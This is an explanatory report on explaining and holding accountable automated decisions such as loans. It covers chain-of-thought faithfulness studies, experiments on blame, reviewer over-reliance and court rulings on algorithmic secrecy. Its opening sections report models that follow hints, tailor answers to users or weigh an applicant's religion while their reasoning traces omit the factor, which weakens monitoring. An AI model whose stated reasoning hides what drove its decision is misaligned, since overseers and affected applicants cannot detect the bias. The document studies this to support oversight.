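Anthropic had reported that its newer models rarely followed hints, which made hint-based tests uninformative. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about experiments run with an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. All thirty models in the study, including Claude Fable 5, still followed wrong hints some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often and rarely mentioned them.

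The study had only summaries of the newest closed models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions that were in the full traces. This makes the comparison between models less fair, but banks that rent these models also get only summaries.

The thirty models also mentioned wrong hints more often than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without help. Young describes a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on logic puzzles. R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

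All these rates depend on who or what method judges the explanations. The Redwood study had two Claude models judge the same R1 traces, and the older one rated them as much less faithful. The study also did not reproduce the 2025 figures for R1. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. It is safer to conclude that omissions are common than to rely on any model's exact score.

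### Information that arrives through a tool

Hints in exam questions are unlike the files a bank's software would read. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by giving 15 open models information about a user's preferences. In one scenario, the question concerned a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the accompanying material suggested the user's politics. The material appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it.

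They considered only questions on which the model took no firm side without this material. For each model they measured how often the answer followed the preference (CFR), and how often the trace of such an answer recorded a decision to tailor it (VCR). The share of all answers that followed the preference without any record of that decision is

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the traces record this in 60% of those cases, 20% of all answers follow the preference without a record of it.

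This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for every model when the information came through a tool. For most models it was also higher when the preference had to be inferred. The five largest models showed the same pattern, so using a bigger model doesn't remove the problem.

Instructions in the system prompt didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between messages and tools narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces became less complete about information in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

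They also measured how much the trace helps a reviewer spot answers tailored to the user. GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one about 70% of the time when it saw only the context and the answer. Adding the trace raised this by one or two points when the information was in the user's message, and by no measurable amount when the information came from a tool. A weaker reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more than two points in every condition. In this test, the trace added little to what a reviewer could learn from the context and the answer.

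These were questions of opinion, and the researchers wrote the tool calls into the conversation themselves. But a model that assesses loans would probably receive much of an applicant's file through tools, so the result is a reason to be cautious about traces in lending.

### Traces of loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* tests loan decisions by changing one detail of an application, running both versions through the model, and counting the pairs in which the decision flips. If significantly more flips go one way than the other, the detail influences the model. The researchers call such an influence an unverbalised bias if fewer than about 30% of the responses in the flipped pairs cite the detail as a reason.

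Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 by changing a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical people with a majority religion, a net difference of about 93 approvals. In the pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one such pair, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the trace for the refusal, but as outweighed by good credit in the trace for the approval. Either trace would look reasonable on its own, so a regulator who read only one file would have no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

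Five of the seven models slightly favoured women in the loan test without citing sex. Mentioning a factor also doesn't prove that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details in its traces but dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

The researchers checked the method by giving a model secret biases through its instructions, and the method detected 85% of them. But it can only detect factors that somebody thinks to test, and some factors that explanations don't mention may be legitimate. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have different biases.

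Reasoning traces tend to be more faithful on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a trace is usually faithful if the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes work in which traces influenced the answer more when a problem required more computation. Many loan decisions are simple enough that a model can make them without written steps, so its trace may well be a justification for a decision it has already reached.

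Young summarises an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can be very informative for monitoring even if they don't mirror the model's computation. An investigator has a strong lead if a trace shows the model weighing an applicant's religion, but learns very little if religion doesn't appear.

### Fixing the method in advance

If a lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference profile before any applications arrive, it can't pick a different reason for an applicant who seems likely to sue. But the original choice still affects everyone. If the lender in the two-input example always uses a reference profile with an income of €50,000 and a debt of €12,000, every refused applicant who earns less than that and owes no more will hear that income was the reason. The lender should therefore record who approved the reference and why they chose it.

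The lender also has to keep the model version fixed, since a retrained model can make nearly the same decisions but produce different explanations. Publishing the reference would make a linear model easier to copy. Filing it with a regulator instead would avoid this and still prevent the lender from changing it later.

### Using a model that people can read

Bordt and colleagues argue that if society won't accept this much discretion, the only solution is to forbid black-box models for this purpose and use interpretable ones. The two-input score is interpretable. It still allows two main reasons, but a court with the formula can calculate both and doesn't have to trust the lender's choice. The lender could show the court the formula in confidence, without publishing it.

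Something similar is possible with written rules. VERDICT, a system described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. It uses a logic solver to derive the decision from formal conditions, rather than asking a language model for a verdict. The solver produces the steps of the derivation, the assumptions behind it and the conditions that would reverse the decision. A reviewer can inspect each of these, override an assumption and run the case again.

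An older method by Lyu and colleagues has a language model translate a question into a program, which a computer then runs. Young notes that this makes the reasoning faithful by construction but doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be written as a program. The language model can also mistranslate. If it misreads "self-employed since March" as "unemployed", the program will run correctly but reach the wrong decision. The record would at least show the wrong fact, which a caseworker could check against the application.

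### Replaying the decision

An organisation that stores the inputs and the exact model can test a disputed decision. An investigator removes one fact, such as a credit inquiry that a credit bureau recorded by mistake, and runs the model again to see whether the decision changes. This gives evidence about the individual case, which overall performance figures can't provide, and it doesn't rely on the system's own explanation.

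With a fixed scoring model, rerunning it once with a fact changed shows whether that fact affected the outcome. Language models are harder to test because the same input can produce different answers. When researchers in the Redwood study repeated questions the models had answered wrongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of them right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. The researchers also found that outputs varied considerably at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

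Suppose a model refuses a loan but approves it when the investigator deletes the applicant's remark about a new job. The difference could easily be chance, so the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* does across many applications. The result would be a statement such as "the remark lowered the chance of approval from 60% to 20%", which a court may find harder to use than a plain yes or no.

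Replaying a decision also requires keeping the model that made it. A bank can archive its own model, but if it rents one, it depends on the provider to keep the old version available. Replay doesn't show which facts to test, but a trace can suggest some, and people who know the case can suggest others.

### Proving that the explanation came from the model

Le Merrer and Trédan hoped that cryptography might let users check explanations without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the model's weights but prevents the lender from changing them undetected. With each decision, the lender sends the applicant an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that a calculation using them was correct.

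Because LIME chooses its test cases at random, a lender could rerun it until it produced a convenient explanation. ExpProof prevents this by having the lender commit to one random number in advance and the applicant supply another. The sum of the two determines the test cases, so neither side controls them.

If the proof passes, the applicant knows that the lender used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation and ran LIME correctly. The lender therefore can't invent a new rule for each person, as a provider can in the bouncer problem.

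Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets about income and credit, using neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units. On a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes. Checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 KB. A bank that refused 1,000 people a day would need up to 25 hours of computing a day to produce the proofs, slightly more than one such server could provide. With a variant of LIME that first looks for the nearest decision boundary, each proof took nearly five minutes. The system also required rounding the model's weights, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. Yadav and colleagues didn't test networks larger than these, which are tiny compared with a language model.

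The proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decision and the explanation already reveal, so someone can still use the explanations to copy the model.

A valid proof also does not show that the explanation is good. Yadav and colleagues warn that a lender could train the model itself to give biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, and that preventing this would require a separate proof of how the lender trained it. In their tests, LIME reported only the five most important inputs out of 14 to 23, so the explanation would omit a forbidden input ranked sixth, and the proof would still be valid. If a lender used the same technique for attributions with a reference profile, the proof would confirm that the lender had used the profile it committed to, but a regulator would still have to judge whether that profile was a fair comparison.

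## Experiments on whom people blame

Even if an organisation can prove that its explanation gives the real reason for a decision, accountability also requires people to blame someone who deserves it. Philosophers disagree about whether explanations help people do so.

### Two opposed arguments

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations can close a "responsibility gap" by making a human decision-maker responsible who otherwise would not be. In their example, a hiring system ranks April last because she is a Black woman. If the system decides alone, there may be a gap because April has been wronged but nobody deserves the blame.

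1. Someone should bear responsibility for such a wrong. The prospect of blame makes people careful, and April should be able to demand an apology from somebody.
2. Often this has to be a person who makes the final decision. The developers and the company that bought the system may have been unable to foresee this particular result, and they may have built and chosen the least biased system possible.
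3. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters.
4. Herbert, the manager who accepts the system's recommendation without an explanation, knows that he is rejecting April. He can't know that he is discriminating against her.
5. Herbert therefore needs the system's reasons before he can be responsible for the discrimination.

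Herbert most needs an explanation when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he puts April among the top three candidates and the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so either choice is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues accept that a good track record can sometimes be enough to resolve the disagreement, and that some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, leave no time for an explanation. Their argument also requires explanations that report what actually produced the system's output, and many don't.

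In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) fear that explanations produced after a decision will hide the people responsible. They start from the idea that we blame someone for acting on bad reasons, so a system whose decisions come with reasons looks like something we can blame, with intentions and the ability to do better. Counterfactual explanations also make refused applicants seem to control the outcome, even when the advice is useless to them. Because designers choose what the explanation contains, they can use it to shift attention from themselves to the system or the applicant, though this could also happen unintentionally.

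The organisation that uses the system may also absorb blame that belongs to the system's designers, because it is closer to the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control because they are the nearest human. Herbert could easily become one, because the explanation gives him enough knowledge to deserve some blame, even if he has little time for each file and no say in how the system works.

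### Adding an explanation

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested whether explanations change whom people blame. In the first of three studies, 209 people read about Taylor, a junior software developer whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job. One group read no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the company each deserved.

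The second study, with 406 people, used a hospital scenario. Taylor arrived with symptoms of a heart attack, and the system classed her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, cited her lack of existing conditions, or cited her gender, and after eight hours she either received medication or died. The third study, with 538 people, added cases of kidney failure and explanations based on race. The researchers also told some participants that the system had learned its own rules, but dropped that comparison because this did not make the system seem more autonomous.

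The table shows how strongly the type of explanation affected blame, measured by partial eta squared. This is roughly the share of the variation in blame that the type of explanation accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Study | Blame for the system | Blame for its developer | Blame for the organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hiring | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.08 |
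| 2, hospital | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3, hospital | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Nearly all of this came from the discriminatory explanations. When the researchers pooled the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not measurably change how much blame anyone received. A discriminatory one increased blame for the developer most and for the organisation somewhat less, but not for the system. A patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital.

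In these experiments, blame depended on whether the system's reason was shameful, so an organisation that can choose among several defensible explanations has a motive to avoid any that sounds discriminatory. Merely giving a reason didn't make people blame either the humans or the system more, so the results support neither side's hopes or fears about ordinary explanations.

The participants' written comments also offer little support for Lima and Grgić-Hlača's earlier worry that the system could become a scapegoat. People who emphasised the machine's role blamed it about 1.8 points more, but they also blamed the developer slightly more, and the organisation about the same. However, an older experiment by Kim and Hinds, which Lima and colleagues cite, found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its own mistake.

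The three studies did not test other parts of the dispute. The explanations were single sentences, and none was a counterfactual. Participants weren't asked whether they blamed anyone in Taylor's position, so the studies can't show whether advice on what to change makes a refused applicant look responsible. The "user" was a company or a hospital, and no individual like Herbert saw the explanation and approved the result. Surveying whom people blame also can't settle who deserves blame, which is the question that concerns Baum and colleagues.

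### Taking the machine out of the case

Participants in those studies could assign each party as much blame as they liked. A court that divides fault has a fixed total, and it can't assign any of it to an AI system, which isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined who receives the AI's share. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases, which included a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted a business's files. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI couldn't bear fault and divided the full 100% again among the other three.

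In the first round, 36% of the jurors whose answers passed the checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them assigned 65% of the fault to the AI for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame the company separately. This is the scapegoating that the 2022 paper predicted, although here the system gave no explanation. Jurors who thought of everyday AI systems as having feelings or self-control were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so seeing AI as a person doesn't seem to be the main cause.

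Three jurors gave identical answers at first for a case about a leaked manuscript, then reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | Person using the AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

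Juror A passed the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B kept the other three shares in proportion, multiplying each by 100/(100 − 15). Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. If the company should answer for everything its AI does, B and C both let blame "leak" to others. By that standard, blame leaked in 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI. If rescaling like B's is acceptable, only C's answer counts as a leak, and the figure is 27%.

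The second figure is more cautious, but even that may be too high. No group answered the original question twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, the results suggest that when people blame a machine and a court then excludes the machine, the victim can lose compensation or the person nearest the machine can pay more.

Blame also depends on how a case describes the people involved. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated the user's and the AI's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose the method, they gave the user 49.7 and the AI 73.7. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal.

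In another of their experiments, the story also included the developer. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause and the user less of one, but their view of the AI didn't change. This fits the concern about hidden designers better than any result in the 2023 studies. Since attributions and counterfactuals don't mention the developer, the user may get more of the blame.

### Professionals who follow or override advice

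Doctors are the most studied of the people who sign off on AI recommendations. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a cancer patient whose doctor received AI advice on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

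| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The later paper prints 60.07 for the third figure in the last column, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

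All four groups judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it. In the 2020 sample this difference was very large, at 1.14 standard deviations (Cohen's d). When the advice was non-standard, the 2020 sample judged a doctor who accepted it slightly less harshly than one who rejected it (d = 0.31), but the later samples showed no significant advantage for accepting it.

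A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives non-standard treatment, so this comparison mixes the effect of the AI's support with the effect of the treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment separates the two. In 2020, the AI's support added 1.22 points whether or not the dose was standard, while giving the standard dose added 0.68. By 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points among Americans. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their study as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the published means and spreads imply that the main effect shrank to about 0.44 standard deviations.

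Radiologists face a similar penalty for disagreeing with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case of bleeding in the brain, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share from half to a third.

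*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which the radiologist read the scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after one reading and 53% after two, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The medical news site AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

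A stored AI recommendation can therefore become evidence that a professional ignored a warning. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried that documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice could affect their liability, since someone might later ask which guidelines justified a rejection. A loan officer who expects the same question has a reason to follow the system's recommendation, or to record as little as possible.

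Because these experiments assign versions of a story at random, they are good evidence that one detail changes what the public thinks. They are much weaker evidence about verdicts. Participants read a short text alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another. In the chemotherapy studies, participants knew that the patient had been harmed, and in the later study they were also told that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. In practice, lawyers may spend most of a case disputing causation. Tobia and colleagues point out that most malpractice claims settle before trial, although what a jury would probably decide still influences the settlement. They also excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though including them didn't change the results.

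The participants in these experiments resemble managers even less. A manager who investigates a bad decision knows the staff involved, can look at the files and may share the blame. None of the experiments put anyone in that position. None of the experiments on doctors varied whether the AI gave reasons for its advice.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Herbert's signature makes him responsible, on Baum and colleagues' account, because the explanation puts him in a position to notice something wrong. Whether reviewers do notice is a matter of fact. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If w is the share that is wrong, and reviewers approve a share A of the wrong recommendations and a share B of the right ones, then the share of errors among the approved cases is

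wA / (wA + (1 − w)B).

| Reviewer | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Errors among approved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Checks, but catches little | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Finds the explanations persuasive | 99% | 98% | 9.9% |
| Finds the errors easy to see | 95% | 40% | 4.5% |

In this invented example, the first three signatures are almost no evidence that a decision was right. Overall accuracy can hide this, since the reviewer who approves everything is right 900 times and the one who checks but catches little is right only 865 times.

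*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments in which people relied on AI advice too little or too much. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They kept their answer in 72% of disagreements and ended up 53.9% accurate, compared with 55.5% for people who had no help. Dell'Acqua found over-reliance among 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters given a system that was 85% accurate chose worse than those given one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort.

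Explanations have mostly not helped people judge when to rely on a system. In several experiments that Buijsman cites, feature attributions or counterfactuals made little or no difference. Lima and colleagues cite other research in which people trusted explanations too much and so followed the system's advice more. If that happened at a bank, staff would sign off on more of the system's recommendations, but their signatures would be no more informative.

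De Jong and colleagues, and separately Vasconcelos and colleagues, both succeeded by designing explanations for a particular task to make the answer easier to check. Over-reliance fell and overall performance improved. In Spatola's experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and continued to after it began to make more mistakes.

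Explanations seem most likely to help reviewers when checking them takes less work than deciding the case afresh. A puzzle solver can follow an explanation step by step and see where it fails. A loan officer who reads that credit history accounted for 59.5% of the gap can't check the figure, because nothing on the screen shows what the right share would be. The officer could, however, check a statement such as "three inquiries since March" against the credit file. Buijsman gives another reason for the failures, that current methods don't really make systems understandable. In the same experiments, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do next. Both accounts could be true, and both are reasons not to treat an attribution on the screen as proof of meaningful review.

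Buijsman recommends against having people only check an AI's output in high-stakes decisions. The AI should instead support them in ways that let them explain the final decision without referring to its hidden reasoning. Herbert would then have to give his own reasons for rejecting April, rather than say that the system ranked her last.

An organisation that keeps the checking role can at least test how reliable its reviewers' approval is. It could mix in some cases with known errors and record how many each reviewer catches, how much time they had, and whether they were free to refuse approval. A reviewer who had forty seconds per file and caught almost none of the planted errors would look much more like a crumple zone than a decision-maker, and the record would suggest that whoever set the time limit was responsible.

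## Laws and rulings on explanation and secrecy

Organisations that don't want to explain a decision usually argue that people would game the system if they knew how it worked, or that competitors would learn a trade secret. Courts in Luxembourg, The Hague and Houston that ruled on such arguments didn't accept secrecy as a reason to leave people unable to challenge a decision, though they didn't order anyone to publish a model.

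### A refused phone contract

The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain how it reached that result. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that the remaining information was protected as a trade secret.

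An Austrian federal court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The company disclosed nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court noticed signs that the explanation was also false. The information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, but the refusal had been based on an assessment that she could not pay even €10 a month.

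The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into her score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation. For a points-based score, the formula and the intervals are most of the decision rule, so a competitor who obtained them would have little need for extraction attacks.

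The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law requires. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice read this wording to cover all relevant information about the procedure and principles that turned CK's data into a result. The GDPR also requires the company to present this information concisely and intelligibly. The right exists so that people can contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

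Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person who receives it. The company can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation, but it doesn't have to hand over the full algorithm. It must make clear which of CK's data it used. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

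That is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the refused card applicant that one fewer credit inquiry would have led to approval. The Court objected to the formula because CK couldn't use it, not because it would reveal too much. With a linear model, the nearest counterfactual can reveal as much as the formula.

The words "actually applied" also legally require an explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain why it reported a good result to CK but a bad one to the phone operator, so a plausible story about equal weighting isn't enough. The Court didn't say how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

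### Who sees the trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because a country can't decide in advance a question that must be weighed case by case. Trade secrets count in that weighing, but they can't justify refusing all information.

A company that claims a trade secret must therefore give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides whether the applicant may see all of it or only part. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the year of scores the expert wanted. With those scores and the data behind them, a judge could look for two customers with the same data but different scores, the test that Le Merrer and Trédan recommend for catching a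 dishonest explanation.

Under the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet can no longer decide for itself what is secret, but CK may never see the information that persuades the judge. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the ruling is likely to cause disputes about when and how companies should consult the authority, and to create more work for authorities.

In this case the scoring company had to provide the explanation, not the phone operator that refused the contract. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, CK could have asked for an explanation only from the phone operator, which didn't know how the score worked.

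### A fraud model that people might adapt to

The Dutch government argued that it had to keep the workings of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) secret so that people could not game the system. SyRI linked government files on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits to pick out people worth investigating for fraud. Civil-society groups sued the state, and a trade union joined them. The Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the legislation had no binding effect because it violated the right to respect for private life.

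The state described only the general design of the model. Each risk indicator carried points, and less likely indicators carried more. A person whose total reached the cut-off became a potential hit. The state wouldn't disclose the indicators, because citizens could then adjust their conduct.

The court did not examine whether people would have done so, though local officials in Colombia did exploit a welfare formula once they knew it. It accepted that fighting fraud could justify such a system, and cited uncontested estimates of between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. But it called the secrecy "a deliberate choice of the State" and held the consequences against the government.

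The judges couldn't verify the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or find out how the indicators had been validated, but they accepted ministers' statements that the system was not using deep learning at the time. Because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, the judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, and they couldn't tell whether the state had dealt with this. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The government didn't have to tell people about the report, and could keep it for up to two years.

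So the court gave the fear of gaming little weight against the need for someone outside the government to check the model. It considered secrecy together with other defects, including the large amount of data and the lack of independent review before each project, so secrecy alone did not make the law invalid. The court also objected to the lack of insight "or at least" of further legal safeguards to make up for it, which leaves room for a secret model with such safeguards. A government that let an independent body inspect the indicators might have a better case.

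The court also refused to order disclosure of the risk models. The claimants could apply for them through the administrative courts, and the finding that the legislation was unlawful didn't oblige the state to release them. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government didn't appeal.

The state also argued as if every change in conduct were harmful. Some examples of indicators were already public in the legislative papers. One was a couple on benefits who live together but are registered at different addresses. If the couple correct their registration, the government has got what it wanted. Another was a person with several lock-up garages and several newly registered vehicles. If that person puts the garages in a friend's name, they have only hidden the evidence. Secrecy is easier to defend for indicators like the garages, but the state withheld both kinds.

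### A formula that the employer couldn't see

From 2011 to 2015 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a scoring system it licensed from the software company SAS. The district itself didn't know the formula. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. The district divided this score by its standard error and put teachers with a result below −2 in the lowest category. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

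The teachers' union argued that the district was violating due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a public body takes away someone's job. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed this claim to go to trial.

The Houston court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. Someone had destroyed the samples, so the controllers couldn't have them tested independently. An appeals court ruled that this was unfair, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director. The Houston court held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores.

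The district had given teachers a general description of EVAAS and a list of the students linked to them, but it admitted they couldn't recalculate a score from this. The union's expert also tried and failed, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Because the system compares teachers with one another, a mistake in one score could alter all the others, so a teacher would need everyone's data to be sure their score was right. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, since that meant paying to run the whole analysis again and might change other teachers' results.

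The district argued that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. The court agreed, but held that SAS's trade secrets didn't allow the district to violate its employees' rights. It said that if a public body bases such important decisions on a secret algorithm that its employees can't properly challenge, the remedy is to strike down the policy and let the vendor keep its secrets.

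The teachers lost their other claims. The court thought using the scores was rational enough, even if they were a blunt tool, and it did not find the rating system too vague. It used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data, not that the score measured good teaching. A cryptographic proof like ExpProof's might one day show, without revealing a vendor's method, that the vendor had applied it correctly, but it wouldn't detect a mistyped test result.

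The ruling came before trial, and the case never produced a final judgment on due process. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed in a settlement to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The case is only indirectly relevant to a private bank, because the constitutional duty applies to public bodies.

### Main reasons in US credit law

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons. Stating that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons don't include figures or what would have changed the outcome, so the law has had less need than the GDPR for a procedure to protect trade secrets.

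The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, has issued guidance on how this duty applies to complex models, and said in a press release that lenders using them must still give specific reasons (CFPB, 2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that this covers models too opaque for the lender itself to identify the reasons. In effect, a lender can't lawfully refuse people using a model it can't explain. A commentary on JD Supra pointed out that the lender must also give the explanation when it uses another company's model.

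Under a second document, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), lenders could not tick the nearest item on the checklist of reasons in the regulator's sample forms if it didn't accurately reflect the real reason. This matters for language models that choose from a short list of standard codes, as in the mortgage experiment in *Hidden in the Reasons*.

The regulator withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), but described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawn documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) and noted that the regulator hadn't disputed the content of any of them.

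The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. The practical change is in enforcement, because the regulator said it would not rely on the withdrawn guidance during its review and was reducing its own enforcement to what statute requires. Refused applicants can still sue, but someone given only two short reasons will seldom know whether they were the real ones.

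### Explanations and logs under the EU AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, such as a loan officer's decision that follows a credit score. The system must be used for a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring or deciding who may receive public benefits. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

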